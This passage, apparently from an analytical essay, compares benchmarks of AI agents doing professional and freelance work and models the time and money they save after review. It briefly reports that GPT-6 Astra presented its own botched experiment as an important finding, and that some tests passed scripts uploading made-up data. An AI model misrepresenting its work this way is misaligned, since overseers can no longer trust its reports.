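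Newer simulations last longer. EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026) describes a test in which agents work through simulated nine-hour days with changing responsibilities and company rules to follow. Claude Fable 5.2 completed 69.6% of the days (39 of 56) and Gemini 4 Carbon completed 55.4% (31 of 56). Thirteen of the 18 models completed less than 20%, so a simulated workplace can still be very hard for most models in late 2026.

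### Tasks that experts write

APEX-Agents tests AI agents on the work of investment banking analysts, management consultants and corporate lawyers. Mercor, a company that hires professionals to produce training material and tests for AI, publishes it. The professionals built mock projects and wrote assignments that an agent has to complete with the files and office software provided.

Mercor's *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead* (2026) gives results as of June 10, for a single attempt at each task. The best model depended on the profession. Claude Fable 5 led in law with 40.9%. Gemini 3.5 Flash, from Google's faster and cheaper line of models, led in banking with 57.0% to Fable 5's 47.7%, and in consulting with 55.5% to Fable 5's 46.4%. Fable 5 averaged 45% over the three professions, nearly three times the 15.8% it reached on RLI a month later.

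*JobBench* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) started its selection of work from workers' preferences rather than the monetary value of tasks. It used a survey in which more than 1,500 workers rated how much they would like AI to take over each of their duties, and kept 35 occupations in which workers were keen to delegate and total wages were high.

Reporters, for example, wanted help most with checking facts against source material. In GDPval's task for reporters, the model receives sources that have already been assembled and edits them into an article. In JobBench's task, the agent compares several years of water-quality data with federal guidance, works out where the water exceeded the limits, identifies the communities most at risk and prepares a package for the editors. Documents in the workspace may contradict one another.

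Professionals sketched the tasks, and AI tools helped to turn the sketches into requests, files and rubrics. The 130 tasks have an average of 3.9 files and about 36 yes-or-no criteria each. Li and colleagues linked the criteria into chains that follow an expert's reasoning, and an agent gets credit for a chain only if it meets every criterion in it. If *w* is the weight of a chain and *z* is 1 when the agent completes it and 0 otherwise, the score for a task is

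Σ*wz* / Σ*w*.

Suppose a task has three chains with weights of 3, 2 and 1. An agent scores 3/6, or 50%, if it completes the first chain, meets four of the five criteria in the second and fails the third. It gets nothing for the second chain, so a correct figure earns no credit if the reasoning behind it was wrong.

In the May 2026 results, Claude Opus 4.7 had the best score on the harder half of the tasks, 45.9%, followed by GPT-5.5 with 42.7%. GPT-5 scored only 8.5%, but it used a different scaffold, which can affect scores. GPT-5.4, for example, scored 38.9% in OpenAI's Codex and 33.1% in OpenClaw. These figures are shares of the available credit, so the share of tasks that agents fully completed must be lower.

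Before accepting a task, Li and colleagues had several agents attempt it repeatedly. They kept it only if more than 90% of its chains had at least one successful attempt. Across the whole benchmark, 95.4% of chains did. AI could therefore do nearly every part of the work, but no single agent could dependably do even half of the harder work. Because of the filter, JobBench also contains little that is entirely beyond AI. RLI had no such filter, so it could include projects that every agent would fail however often it tried.

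JobBench also provides some direct evidence that real documents do not make work harder for models than synthetic ones. All the files in its easier half come from the real world, mostly from public records, while nearly half of those in its harder half are synthetic. Models still scored higher on the easier half, which requires no evidence from the web and fewer difficult steps of reasoning.

### UpBench and its simple Upwork jobs

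Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), a team at Upwork, built *UpBench* from jobs on the company's marketplace. Most of RLI's projects came from the same marketplace, but AI systems scored much higher on *UpBench*.

Yi and colleagues started from jobs that a freelancer had completed and a client had paid for. They kept only those with a fixed price rather than an hourly rate, a single stage of work and clearly defined requirements. Experienced freelancers then checked whether each job post contained enough information to do the work, and another expert verified the jobs that passed. This left 322 jobs, which Yi and colleagues describe as simple, well-defined and low in complexity.

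The jobs fall into eight categories: accounting and consulting, administrative support, data science, engineering and architecture, sales and marketing, translation, software development, and writing. There is no category for design, video or audio. Typical work includes data entry, financial planning and collecting sales leads.

A freelancer from the relevant field wrote a rubric of 5 to 20 criteria for each job and labelled each criterion as critical, important, optional or a pitfall. A job counts as complete only if the deliverable meets every critical and important criterion. Freelancers also graded the deliverables and explained their verdict on each criterion.

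The agents were basic ones that could read attachments and save files but had no web access. But the published procedure gives the agents the rubric, so they may have known exactly what the graders would check. When an agent failed, it could receive the grader's comments and try again.

| Model | Completed on the first attempt | Completed after one round of feedback | Retried jobs that then passed |
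|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 39.8% | 51.2% | 23.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19.9% | 32.3% | 18.0% |
| GPT-5 | 19.6% | 33.5% | 19.0% |

The totals after feedback are slightly too low, because not every failed job got a second attempt. If Claude had retried all its failures with the same success, its total would have been

39.8% + 60.2% × 23.3% ≈ 53.8%.

The feedback may explain only part of the improvement. An agent's work varies between attempts, so some jobs would probably have passed the second time without any comments. The main results don't include retries without feedback, which would show how many. Even with an expert's comments, the best agent failed almost half of the jobs, which were chosen for their simplicity.

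Results differed greatly between fields. Claude completed 68% of the software jobs and 56% of those in engineering and architecture, but only 21% of the administrative jobs and 17% of the translations. If UpBench had included only its three technical categories, Claude would have scored at least 56%. Without those categories, it would have completed about a third of the jobs.

Yi and colleagues also grouped the criteria by topic. Requirements for the structure and data of financial reports made up 3.4% of all criteria but 7.5% of the failures. General requirements for a deliverable's format and content accounted for the largest share of failures, 15.5%, but they made up an even larger share of the criteria, so agents failed them slightly less often than average.

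### Why UpBench and RLI disagree

GPT-5 succeeded on 19.6% of UpBench's jobs but only 1.7% of RLI's projects. Clients had paid for the work in both tests, apart from a few RLI projects, which leaves how the researchers chose and judged the jobs as the remaining explanation for the gap.

One difference is size, since UpBench's jobs are simple by design, but length explains little of RLI's low scores.

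The kinds of work differ more. UpBench has none of the animation, audio and graphic design that make up much of RLI, but it includes several kinds of work that RLI leaves out, such as writing and most software. Including writing made little difference for GPT-5, which completed only 14% of UpBench's writing jobs. It did much better in technical fields, completing 53% of the software jobs. It completed 30% of the jobs in engineering and architecture, and these account for about 27 of its roughly 63 successes. Claude Sonnet 4, by contrast, completed 51% of the writing jobs, so the effect of leaving out writing depends heavily on the model.

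UpBench also uses a different standard, with rubrics that emphasise objective points a grader can check quickly. Yi and colleagues warn that meeting these points doesn't mean a client would accept the work. A grader with a rubric might pass a spreadsheet that has all the right columns but is awkward to use, while RLI's evaluators, who judge the deliverable as a whole, might reject it.

We can't tell from the published scores how much each of these differences contributes. Grading UpBench's deliverables with RLI's method would at least show the effect of the grading standard. But none of the differences depends on whether the work was a real commission.

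For Agents' Last Exam, more than 300 experts helped turn completed projects from 55 occupations into tasks that a program can grade, according to an announcement by the computer scientist Dawn Song quoted in the newsletter *AI #172*. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks that it answered itself, and GPT-5.5 passed 23.8%.

On RLI, Fable 5 passed two and a half times as many projects as GPT-5.5. One possible reason for the difference is that automatic grading doesn't measure what Fable 5 is better at. A program can check a ring's dimensions but can hardly detect crude-looking prongs.

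### An organisation's own work

Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) describes a trial from February in which Anson Ho, a researcher there, gave AI agents three jobs that he or his colleagues had already done.

In one task, Claude Code had to rebuild a website that lets visitors experiment with an economic model of automation with more than forty parameters. The new site looked good and worked, but many of its forecasts were far from the original's, and it had no way to compare two sets of assumptions.

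Ho also asked Claude Opus 4.5 to write an article about how well people had forecast AI progress in 2025. He supplied the survey questions and all the results. The first draft had no graphs and skipped some of the questions. Ho made about forty comments over two rounds, and Claude fixed some of the problems but introduced others. Ho found so many small errors that he would rather have rewritten the article from scratch.

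The remaining job was to move a finished article from Google Docs to the newsletter service Substack and to Epoch's website, which takes Ho about two hours of tedious copying. Claude could not copy the whole text. ChatGPT Atlas transferred the main text but made up the footnotes. At one point it moved the cursor over the button that would have sent the garbled article to more than ten thousand subscribers. Ho was able to intervene before anything was sent, but this kind of risk is why most researchers prefer to test agents in a simulation.

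Ho gave AI a 5% to 10% chance of managing each job by the end of 2026, and a 50% chance by dates ranging from late 2027 to early 2029. He had picked work that he expected to be hard for AI, and spent only 30 to 60 minutes trying to get each job done, so the three failures are weak evidence of how much of his week's work AI could do. The answers to tasks taken from an organisation's own work may also be public. Epoch had already published the original website and article, and Claude Code was given the website to copy.

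In October Epoch followed up with a larger test, the Epoch Automation Reports. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. Six models attempted them. Each model had its own workspace and Google account. It received about as much background as a new employee would, but it couldn't ask for help and had only one attempt.

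*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each met 65% of the rubric items on average. However, Epoch would have rejected or sent back every deliverable if an employee had submitted it.

The models did best at well-defined work such as coding and data analysis, and worse at tasks that required judgement. When GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other AI models, it limited the length of their answers so severely that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's graphics to learn from, but produced a cluttered chart where Epoch's designer had made a simple one.

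The experiment illustrates why meeting 65% of the rubric items may be worth much less than doing 65% of the work. A report on it could be clearly written, properly formatted and complete, but have the wrong main finding. Someone at Epoch would then have to notice the mistake, rerun the experiment and rewrite the conclusions.

Still, counting work as a failure because it needs revision is a strict standard. Editors and managers send back a lot of human work, and Ho relies on colleagues' comments when he writes. The results would be easier to interpret if a few new employees had done the same 11 tasks in one attempt without asking any questions. They might have met far more rubric items than the models did and still produced fewer than 11 acceptable deliverables.

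The small number of tasks also limits what we can conclude from a success rate of zero. If the 11 tasks are a random sample of similar work, 11 failures are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true success rate of up to about 24%. The October result is therefore consistent with the rates of about 20% that the best agents had reached on RLI.

Epoch also removed chart-making from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable basic chart on its first try. Epoch now partly automates that task in its daily work. Including it with a perfect score would have raised the average only from 65% to about 68%, but Epoch would have reported one success in 12 tasks instead of none in 11. Removing solved tasks is reasonable if the aim is to find out what AI still can't do, but the resulting score can't show how much of Epoch's work AI has already taken over.

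None of the six models in Hong's November follow-up met the standard for an employee either, although two of them, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, led Epoch's index of general AI capabilities, which combines results from many benchmarks.

### Do real commissions always produce lower scores?

The scores of three models show that real commissions aren't always harder than invented tasks. If they were, every model would score lower on UpBench and RLI than on GDPval and JobBench. A dash means that the model has no published score to compare.

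| Test | Source of the tasks | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Written by experts | 39.0% | – | 84.9% |
| UpBench, first attempt | Past commissions | 19.6% | 39.8% | – |
| JobBench, harder half | Written by experts with help from AI | 8.5% | 18.4% | 42.7% |
| RLI | Mostly past commissions | 1.7% | – | 6.3% |

GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 both did more than twice as well on UpBench's real jobs as on JobBench's constructed ones, even though UpBench requires a deliverable to meet every important criterion and JobBench gives partial credit within a task. The agents also had web access on JobBench but not on UpBench.

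GPT-5's scores vary more within each kind of source than the general claim suggests. Its score on GDPval is between four and five times its score on JobBench, although experts wrote the tasks for both. Its scores on UpBench and RLI, which both use commissioned work, are even further apart.

Later models provide more counterexamples. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 21.25% of RLI's projects but only 9.2% of its attempts at the tax assignments that Finley and colleagues added to DAYJOB. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) reports a best score of 12% on specialist tasks in fields such as chip design, law and finance, which the researchers made very hard for current models.

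Whether a task comes from a real job may still matter when everything else is equal. Real jobs can contain problems that a test writer wouldn't think of, and someone who writes a task knows what the answer should be. To measure this effect, researchers could ask experts to write a matching assignment for each of a set of real commissions, with the same length, file types and standard for passing. None of the evaluations described here includes such a comparison. The results so far suggest that any effect is much smaller than the effect of choosing simple jobs over complex ones, or engineering over animation.

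That makes it important to know how common each kind of job is. UpBench and RLI both draw on the same market, but neither is a random sample of it. If jobs like UpBench's made up half of all freelance jobs and projects like RLI's made up the other half, GPT-5's overall success rate would be

0.5 × 19.6% + 0.5 × 1.7% ≈ 10.7%.

If nine in ten jobs were like UpBench's, it would be 17.8%. The share of the money GPT-5 could earn would probably be lower than either figure, because large, complex projects usually pay more than simple ones.

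## From success rates to money and time saved

An agent's success rate doesn't show how much money or time the agent saves. The agent may succeed on the cheaper jobs, and its failures take up time because somebody has to check the work to find out which jobs it completed. Several benchmarks therefore convert success rates into dollars or hours. The same deliverables can look valuable or nearly worthless depending on what the conversion counts.

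### SWE-Lancer's million dollars

SWE-Lancer, OpenAI's programming benchmark from February 2025, has a price on every task. Its 1,488 Upwork jobs are worth $1 million in total, according to TechTalks' *Claude 3.5 Sonnet outperforms GPT-4o and o1 in software engineering* (2025). All the jobs involve one company's software, Expensify's, according to Inspect Evals' *SWE-Lancer*, the guide to a version of the test that the UK government hosts. The Decoder reports prices from $50 for a simple bug fix to $32,000 for a complex feature.

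In the coding tasks, a model has to fix a bug or add a feature, and automated tests then use the program as a customer would. One $1,000 job was to fix profile pictures that differed from page to page. Its test logs in, uploads pictures and checks what happens between accounts.

In the management tasks, the model picks one of the proposals that freelancers submitted for a job. Its choice counts as correct if the original manager chose the same proposal. This standard is less certain, because more than one proposal may be technically sound. It is also easier to meet by luck, since a random guess among four proposals is right a quarter of the time, whereas random code almost never passes a test.

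Models earn the listed price for both coding and management tasks, so the dollar totals favor models that are better at choosing than at programming. GPT-4o earned $304,000, or 30% of the money, although it solved only 8% of the public coding tasks. It agreed with the managers on 37% of the public management tasks, and management tasks probably supplied most of its earnings. OpenAI's o1 earned $380,000. Claude 3.5 Sonnet earned the most, over $400,000, and solved 26.2% of the coding tasks and 44.9% of the management tasks.

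Later OpenAI announcements cover only the public coding tasks and use different units. *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025) reports dollars, while *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026) reports the share of tasks solved.

| Model | Published | Public coding tasks solved | Earnings on them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | February 2025 | 26.2% | – |
| o3 | August 2025 | – | $86,000 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | – | $112,000 |
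| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 74.6% | – |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | February 2026 | 81.4% | – |

GPT-5.3-Codex's 81.4% seems to be the latest published score. Its share of the money could be lower, because the jobs it failed could be the higher-paying ones.

The set of tasks has also changed. When OpenAI tested GPT-5.2, it left out 40 of the 237 public coding tasks because they did not run on its systems. Even if the model had failed all 40, it would have scored 62%, so the omission can't explain most of the rise since Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Inspect Evals now lists 198 coding tasks and 265 management tasks but excludes three of the coding tasks as faulty, leaving 460 tasks in total.

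GPT-5.2's high score didn't carry over to other kinds of freelance work, since it passed only six of RLI's projects.

### Dollars earned on RLI

Mazeika and colleagues calculated each agent's hypothetical earnings by adding up what the human versions of the projects it passed had cost.

| Agent | Projects passed | Dollars earned | Share of $143,991 | Average per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manus | 6 | $1,720 | 1.2% | $287 |
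| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5 | $1,280 | 0.9% | $256 |
| GPT-5 | 4 | $1,180 | 0.8% | $295 |
| Grok 4 | 5 | $858 | 0.6% | $172 |
| ChatGPT agent | 3 | $520 | 0.4% | $173 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2 | $210 | 0.1% | $105 |

Manus completed six projects, 2.5% of the total, but earned only 1.2% of the money, so its successes were cheaper than average, though not unusually cheap. Six projects picked at random would also often be worth less than 2.5% of the money, because a few expensive projects pull the average up to $633, while the median is only $200.

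This measure is also unstable because RLI includes projects that cost over $10,000. If Manus had passed one more project, and that project had cost $10,000, its automation rate would have risen from 2.5% to 2.9%, but its share of the money would have risen from 1.2% to 8.1%.

The Center for AI Safety does not seem to have published dollar figures for the 2026 agents. If Fable 5's 38 successes were worth as much on average as Manus's, it would have earned about $10,900, or 7.6% of the money. If they were worth as much as the average project, it would have earned about twice that.

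### Autoflation

No client would pay an agent $287 for work that cost $3 to produce, at least not for long. Mazeika and colleagues therefore also measure *autoflation*, the percentage by which AI reduces the cost of completing all of RLI's projects. For each project, they take the cheapest acceptable version, whether a human or an AI made it:

autoflation = 1 − Σ min(*H*, *A*) / Σ *H*.

Here *H* is the human's price for a project and *A* is the cost of the cheapest agent that completed it. If every agent failed, *A* is infinite, so the human's price applies.

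Suppose a client needs a logo for $100, an interactive chart for $300 and an animation for $1,600. One agent makes an acceptable logo for $2 and fails at the rest. Another makes the logo for $5 and the chart for $10. The cheapest way to get all three is

$2 + $10 + $1,600 = $1,612,

compared with $2,000 for human work alone. Autoflation is 1 − 1,612/2,000, or 19.4%, although AI completed two of the three projects. If AI could do only the animation, for $40, autoflation would be 78%.

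Based on the published earnings, autoflation for the real projects in 2025 was at most 4.6% and can't have been much below Manus's 1.2%. The upper limit assumes that no two agents succeeded at the same project, which would put their combined earnings at $6,626, including those from a second test of GPT-5.

Even that small saving assumes that the client knows in advance which agent will succeed at which project. The formula leaves out the cost of failed attempts and of checking the work. Running one agent on all 240 projects, at the 2025 average of $2.34 each, costs about $560. Evaluators took 11.4 minutes per deliverable, or about 46 hours for all 240. RLI's freelancers earned about $23 an hour on these projects, so checking at that rate would cost about $1,060. The total of about $1,620 would have used up nearly all of the $1,720 that Manus's successes were worth.

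### GDPval's allowance for checking and redoing

Patwardhan and colleagues included both of these costs in their analysis of GDPval. They imagined an expert who gives a task to a model, reviews the result and does the whole job personally if the result isn't good enough. The expected time is

*M* + *R* + (1 − *w*)*H*,

where *M* is the model's working time, *R* the review time, *w* the chance that the model's work is good enough and *H* the time the expert needs. They used the win-or-tie rate for *w*. On GDPval's public tasks, *H* averaged 404 minutes and *R* averaged 109. GPT-5 took about 4.5 minutes, so the expected time was

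4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 ≈ 360 minutes.

GPT-5 was 90 times as fast as the experts, but an expert who used it this way would work only 1.12 times as fast as one who didn't. The researchers also calculated what would happen if the expert kept asking for new attempts until one was good enough.

| Model | Win-or-tie rate | Model's speed alone | One attempt, then redo | Repeated attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
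| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327× | 0.87× | 0.46× |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186× | 1.02× | 1.06× |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161× | 1.08× | 1.28× |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90× | 1.12× | 1.39× |

GPT-4o was by far the fastest model, but using it would have slowed the expert down. The savings in money were similar to the savings in time. GPT-5 alone was 474 times cheaper than an expert, but the whole process was only 1.18 times cheaper with one attempt and 1.63 times cheaper with repeated attempts.

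The figures for repeated attempts are probably too high, at least for a user who simply asks again. They are based on the same chance of success for every attempt, but a model that fails a task once is likely to fail it again. On UpBench, Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded less often on retries than on first attempts, even with an expert's comments.

When OpenAI released GPT-5.2, it advertised the model as more than 11 times as fast as experts at less than 1% of the cost. Those figures also exclude review. If GPT-5.2 took an eleventh of the expert's time and reviews still took 109 minutes, its 70.9% win-or-tie rate would make the expert about 1.5 times as fast. Review time would limit the speedup to 3.7 times (404/109) even if the model were perfect and answered instantly, so beyond a certain point, faster reviewing would help more than a better model.

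### The break-even point

Leaving out the model's own time gives a simple rule for when an attempt is worthwhile. If *a* is the acceptance rate, one attempt saves time when

*R* + (1 − *a*)*H* < *H*,

which simplifies to

*a* > *R*/*H*.

Using AI saves working time only if the acceptance rate (*a*) exceeds the review time (*R*) divided by the time a human would take to do the work (*H*). If review takes one hour, the acceptance rate has to exceed 1/7, or 14%, for a 7-hour task and 1/11.5, or about 9%, for an 11.5-hour project, the median on RLI. The share of working time saved is *a* − *R*/*H*.

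| Agent and test | Acceptance rate | Break-even | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 on GDPval, 2025 | 47.6% | 14.3% | 33% |
| GPT-5.5 on GDPval, April 2026 | 84.9% | 14.3% | 71% |
| Manus on RLI, 2025 | 2.5% | 8.7% | −6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 on RLI, July 2026 | 8.3% | 8.7% | −0.4% |
| Fable 5 on RLI, July 2026 | 15.8% | 8.7% | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 on RLI, October 2026 | 21.25% | 8.7% | 13% |

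On these assumptions, trying an agent on every project wasted time in 2025 but became worthwhile during 2026, even though the agents still failed at most projects. At the 41.3% rate that Hinchcliffe reports, Fable 5.2 would save about 33%, the same as Claude Opus 4.1 on GDPval a year earlier.

The results depend heavily on how long the review takes. If it takes 109 minutes, as it did for GDPval's graders, the break-even point on GDPval is 27%, which GPT-5 still exceeds. If it takes 11.4 minutes, as it did for RLI's evaluators, the break-even point for the median project is only 1.7%, so even Manus would have saved a little time. But those evaluators had a finished human version to compare with, which a client would not have.

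The rule also treats human work as needing no review. If a manager spends as long checking an employee's work as checking the AI's, the break-even point falls to *R*/(*R* + *H*). With GDPval's figures, it falls from 27% to 21%.

People can also choose what to delegate, which makes a low average score less discouraging. Suppose all six of Manus's successes came from 24 projects of a recognisable kind, such as simple advertisements. A client who gave Manus only those projects would get a 25% success rate, well above the break-even point. But the client would have to know in advance which kind of project suits Manus, and six successes are hardly enough to find out.

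Leaving out the model's cost was reasonable in 2025 but is less so now. Using a model saves money only if its acceptance rate exceeds the combined cost of an attempt and its review, divided by the human's price. With $23 for an hour of review and the average RLI price of $633, the $2.34 attempts of 2025 needed a 4% acceptance rate to break even. If Fable 5 had used its full $150 allowance on every project, it would have needed 27%, well above its actual rate of 15.8%. At that rate, it would have saved money only if it spent less than about $77 per project on average. That limit would be lower if the projects it completed successfully had below-average human prices.

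### Are failed attempts worthless?

In Patwardhan and colleagues' formula, the expert starts again after a failure, but a failed attempt may still be a useful draft. In about half of GPT-5's losses on GDPval, its work was acceptable but weaker than the human's. On SWE-Lancer, agents often found the faulty code faster than a person would, according to TechTalks, but fixed only part of the problem, and a programmer could start from that partial fix.

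If a failed attempt saves a share *s* of the human work, the break-even condition becomes

*a* + *s*(1 − *a*) > *R*/*H*.

With one hour of review, Manus would have broken even on the median RLI project if its failed attempts had saved the freelancer just over 6% of the work. Saving that much seems possible with a half-finished website, but not with an empty folder. A bad draft can also waste time, as it did for the Epoch AI researcher who would rather have rewritten Claude's article from scratch.

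Sending the work back with comments is another option, and it rescued some of the failed jobs on UpBench. Yi and colleagues use a simple model to decide when this is worth paying for. If a method succeeds with probability *s*, a success is worth *V* and the method costs *c*, its expected value is *sV* − *c*. A more reliable but more expensive method is better when *V* exceeds

(*c*₂ − *c*₁) / (*s*₂ − *s*₁).

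Feedback raised Claude Sonnet 4's completion rate by 11.4 percentage points. If an expert's comments add $10 to the average cost of a job, they are worth paying for when a success is worth more than $10/0.114, or about $88. Below that value, the client does better to skip the comments and accept the higher risk of failure. For very valuable jobs, Yi and colleagues' simulation favours having a human do all the work. The simulation leaves out any harm that a bad deliverable might cause.

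### Mistakes that reviewers miss

The calculations so far assume that reviewers catch every failure. This is unrealistic, since GDPval's experts agreed with one another only 71% of the time. Missed failures can make AI appear to save more time, because nobody spends time redoing the work.

Suppose that reviewers catch nine failures in ten and that each missed failure eventually costs 70 hours, ten times as long as the task. With GPT-5's 39% acceptance rate and one hour of review, the expected time for a 7-hour task is

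1 + 0.61 × (0.9 × 7 + 0.1 × 70) ≈ 9.1 hours.

With perfect reviewing, the total would be 5.3 hours, so the missed failures turn a time saving of a quarter into a loss of almost a third. GPT-5.5's higher acceptance rate would still bring the total down to about 3 hours.

Some missed mistakes could do far more harm than wasting time. Experts rated about 3% of GPT-5's losses on GDPval as catastrophic, a category that includes recommending fraud or an action that would injure somebody. Those losses were about 1.8% of all its deliverables.

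Based on cost figures from Patwardhan and colleagues, using GPT-5 once and redoing its failures saves about $54 per task. If reviewers missed one catastrophic deliverable in ten, one would get through in roughly every 550 tasks. A single mistake costing more than about $30,000 would cancel the savings from all 550. A wrong diagnosis or bad legal advice could easily cost that much, while a rude reply to a customer probably would not. The researchers acknowledge that their savings estimates leave out the cost of catastrophic mistakes.

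OpenAI does not seem to have published the same breakdown for its later models. If 3% of GPT-5.5's losses were catastrophic too, that would be only about 0.5% of its deliverables. But reviewers might catch a smaller share of these failures, because people who rarely find faults tend to check less carefully. Human experts also make dangerous mistakes, but the researchers did not measure how often, so it is unclear how much risk AI adds.

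## What the results imply about overstated benchmarks and slow adoption

In April 2026, GPT-5.5 could on paper more than halve the time experts needed for GDPval's tasks, even counting the time they spent reviewing its work and redoing its failures. Yet few people seem to have lost their jobs to AI. Fortune's *ChatGPT said you'd lose your jobs right now* (2026) reports a nationally representative poll of 1,250 employed adults, which found that about 3% had lost a job to AI between 2023 and 2026, while 6% had moved into roles that AI created and 9% had won promotions linked to it. The poll missed anyone who had lost a job to AI and not found another, so the true figure for job losses is probably higher, but it would have to be several times higher to suggest mass replacement.

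The diffusion-lag and measurement-error explanations account for this contrast differently, and each can draw on one of the two tests.

### Two arguments

GDPval supports an argument for slow adoption:

1. Models match experts on GDPval's tasks.
2. Those tasks are representative of the experts' occupations.
3. A tool that can do so much of people's work would have large economic effects if organisations made full use of it.
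4. The effects so far are small.
5. So organisations are not yet making full use of it.

RLI supports an argument for overstated benchmarks:

1. Agents fail most of RLI's projects.
2. Those projects are representative of remote work.
3. AI has large economic effects only when it can do whole projects without a person.
4. So small effects are what AI's ability predicts.
5. Benchmarks with high scores predict large effects, so they overstate that ability.

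Neither research team makes the whole argument. Patwardhan and colleagues come closest to the slow-adoption explanation when they call adoption rates, usage patterns and growth figures "lagging indicators". But adoption would also look weak if AI couldn't do the work, so this doesn't show that a lag explains today's small effects. Their historical examples, such as electricity and computers, all eventually succeeded, but a sceptic could list other technologies that companies tried and dropped.

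### Testing the argument from GDPval

In 2025 GDPval's results gave little reason to expect large effects. An expert who tried GPT-5 once on each task and redid its failures would have saved about 11% of the time. Suppose that such tasks filled a third of the working week. The total saving would have been

1/3 × 11% ≈ 3.7%,

even if every expert had used the model. Patwardhan and colleagues put total earnings in GDPval's 44 occupations at $3 trillion a year, so the saving would have been worth about $110 billion, or roughly 0.4% of US gross domestic product. Nobody needs slow adoption to explain why an effect of that size was hard to see.

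With GPT-5.5's win-or-tie rate, the same calculation gives a saving of 58% per task and 19% of the week, worth nearly $600 billion. If the economy shows no sign of that, either people aren't using the model or GDPval's tasks don't represent their work well.

GDPval leaves out much of the communication and tacit knowledge involved in paid work. A financial analyst may have to press a colleague for missing figures, remember that the finance director distrusts one of the data sources, and work out whether anyone needs the report.

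These omissions also reduce the savings on the tasks that GDPval does include, because somebody has to write the missing context into the request. An analyst who already knows the context can do the task without writing it down. If writing a request as complete as GDPval's takes an hour, the saving per task with GPT-5.5 falls from 58% to 43%.

Even if organisations made full use of a capable tool, employment might not change much. OpenAI's *Modeling an AI jobs transition* (2026), an analysis of 921 occupations with 148 million US jobs, lists several reasons why an occupation can survive even if AI can do many of its tasks. Customers may want to deal with a person, an institution may need someone to be accountable, or lower costs may raise demand. If an architect draws floor plans in half the time, halves the price and gets twice as many orders, the architect works as many hours as before.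 OpenAI has a commercial interest in reassuring workers, but the reasoning is sound. Steady employment is therefore weak evidence that organisations have been slow to adopt AI, and data on output and prices would be more informative.

### Testing the argument from RLI

RLI's projects cover only part of the freelance market, although Mazeika and colleagues describe the benchmark as spanning the large part of the economy that consists of computer-based work. Most salaried office workers don't sell self-contained projects to strangers, so an agent's failure at 3D animation is weak evidence of how much time it could save in an accounts department.

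The bigger weakness is the premise that AI matters only when it can do a whole project. Suppose a floor plan takes a freelancer 11.5 hours, including three hours to trace the scanned drawing. An agent that can trace the drawing accurately but gets everything else wrong would fail the project, and if every project went like this, the automation rate would be zero. But a freelancer who used the agent for the tracing would save up to 26% of the time.

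Upwork's data suggest that this kind of help is common. Axios' *AI job substitution is real, but narrow, per new study* (2025) reports that more than twice as many workers used AI to assist their work as used it for automation. In a later Upwork report, summarised by the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026), agents had limited success completing simple tasks alone and did significantly better with human help. Upwork makes money when clients hire people, so it has an interest in these findings, but they are what we would expect if agents rarely finish a job alone.

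The conclusion that other benchmarks overstate ability doesn't follow from RLI's scores, because an agent can fail at an animation and still write an excellent report. Mazeika and colleagues interpret GDPval as predicting that workers will get faster, and RLI as predicting that few will be replaced. If workers don't get faster, slow adoption could still be the reason, even though RLI's scores explain why few are replaced.

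### Which mixtures fit both results

A simple formula shows why the two explanations are hard to separate. Let *f* be the share of working time that people spend on tasks like GDPval's, *q* the share of those tasks on which they use AI as the tests assume, and *s* the saving on each. The total saving is

*f* × *q* × *s*.

Suppose economists measured a total saving of 2% of working time, and *s* is 58%, as calculated for GPT-5.5. Then *f* × *q* must be about 3.4%, which many combinations of *f* and *q* satisfy.

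| Share of working time on tasks like GDPval's (*f*) | Share of those tasks on which people use AI (*q*) | Main reason for the small effect |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7% | Slow adoption |
| 20% | 17% | Both |
| 10% | 34% | Both |
| 3.4% | 100% | GDPval's tasks are a small part of the work |

All four rows are compatible with GPT-5.5's 84.9% on GDPval and its 6.3% on RLI. In the bottom row, GDPval's score is accurate for its own tasks, and the mistake is treating it as a score for whole jobs. A benchmark can also score its own tasks wrongly, as when software tests passed scripts that uploaded made-up data. That would reduce *s*, so people would have to use AI more to produce the same 2%.

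Researchers can't tell these cases apart with better benchmarks alone. They would need to record how people spend their working hours and which tasks they use AI for.

The two tests rule out the extremes, at least for some kinds of work. Slow adoption can't be the main reason AI replaced few animators and 3D designers in 2025, because the agents of the time could hardly ever do their projects. But if a firm still writes every routine, self-contained report by hand in late 2026, AI's inability to do the work is a poor explanation. Both explanations could be right within one firm, since it might employ both a designer and an analyst.

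### What the rising scores change

The best win-or-tie rate on GDPval rose from 47.6% to 84.9% between September 2025 and April 2026. This strengthens the case for slow adoption as an explanation, since it is now much more plausible that models match experts on the tasks. It also makes slow adoption less surprising, because the improvement is so recent. No firm could use GPT-5.5 before its release that spring, and a firm that then spent six months on testing and training would not have put it to use until the autumn. Economic data from mid-2026 therefore largely reflect what earlier, weaker models could do.

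The argument from RLI weakens as scores rise. At an automation rate of 2.5%, one would expect AI to replace almost no workers. That expectation is much less reasonable at Claude Opus 5.5's 21.25%, and even less so at the 41.3% that Hinchcliffe reports for Fable 5.2. If the rate keeps climbing and clients still hire as many animators and designers as before, AI's lack of ability will no longer explain the slow adoption.

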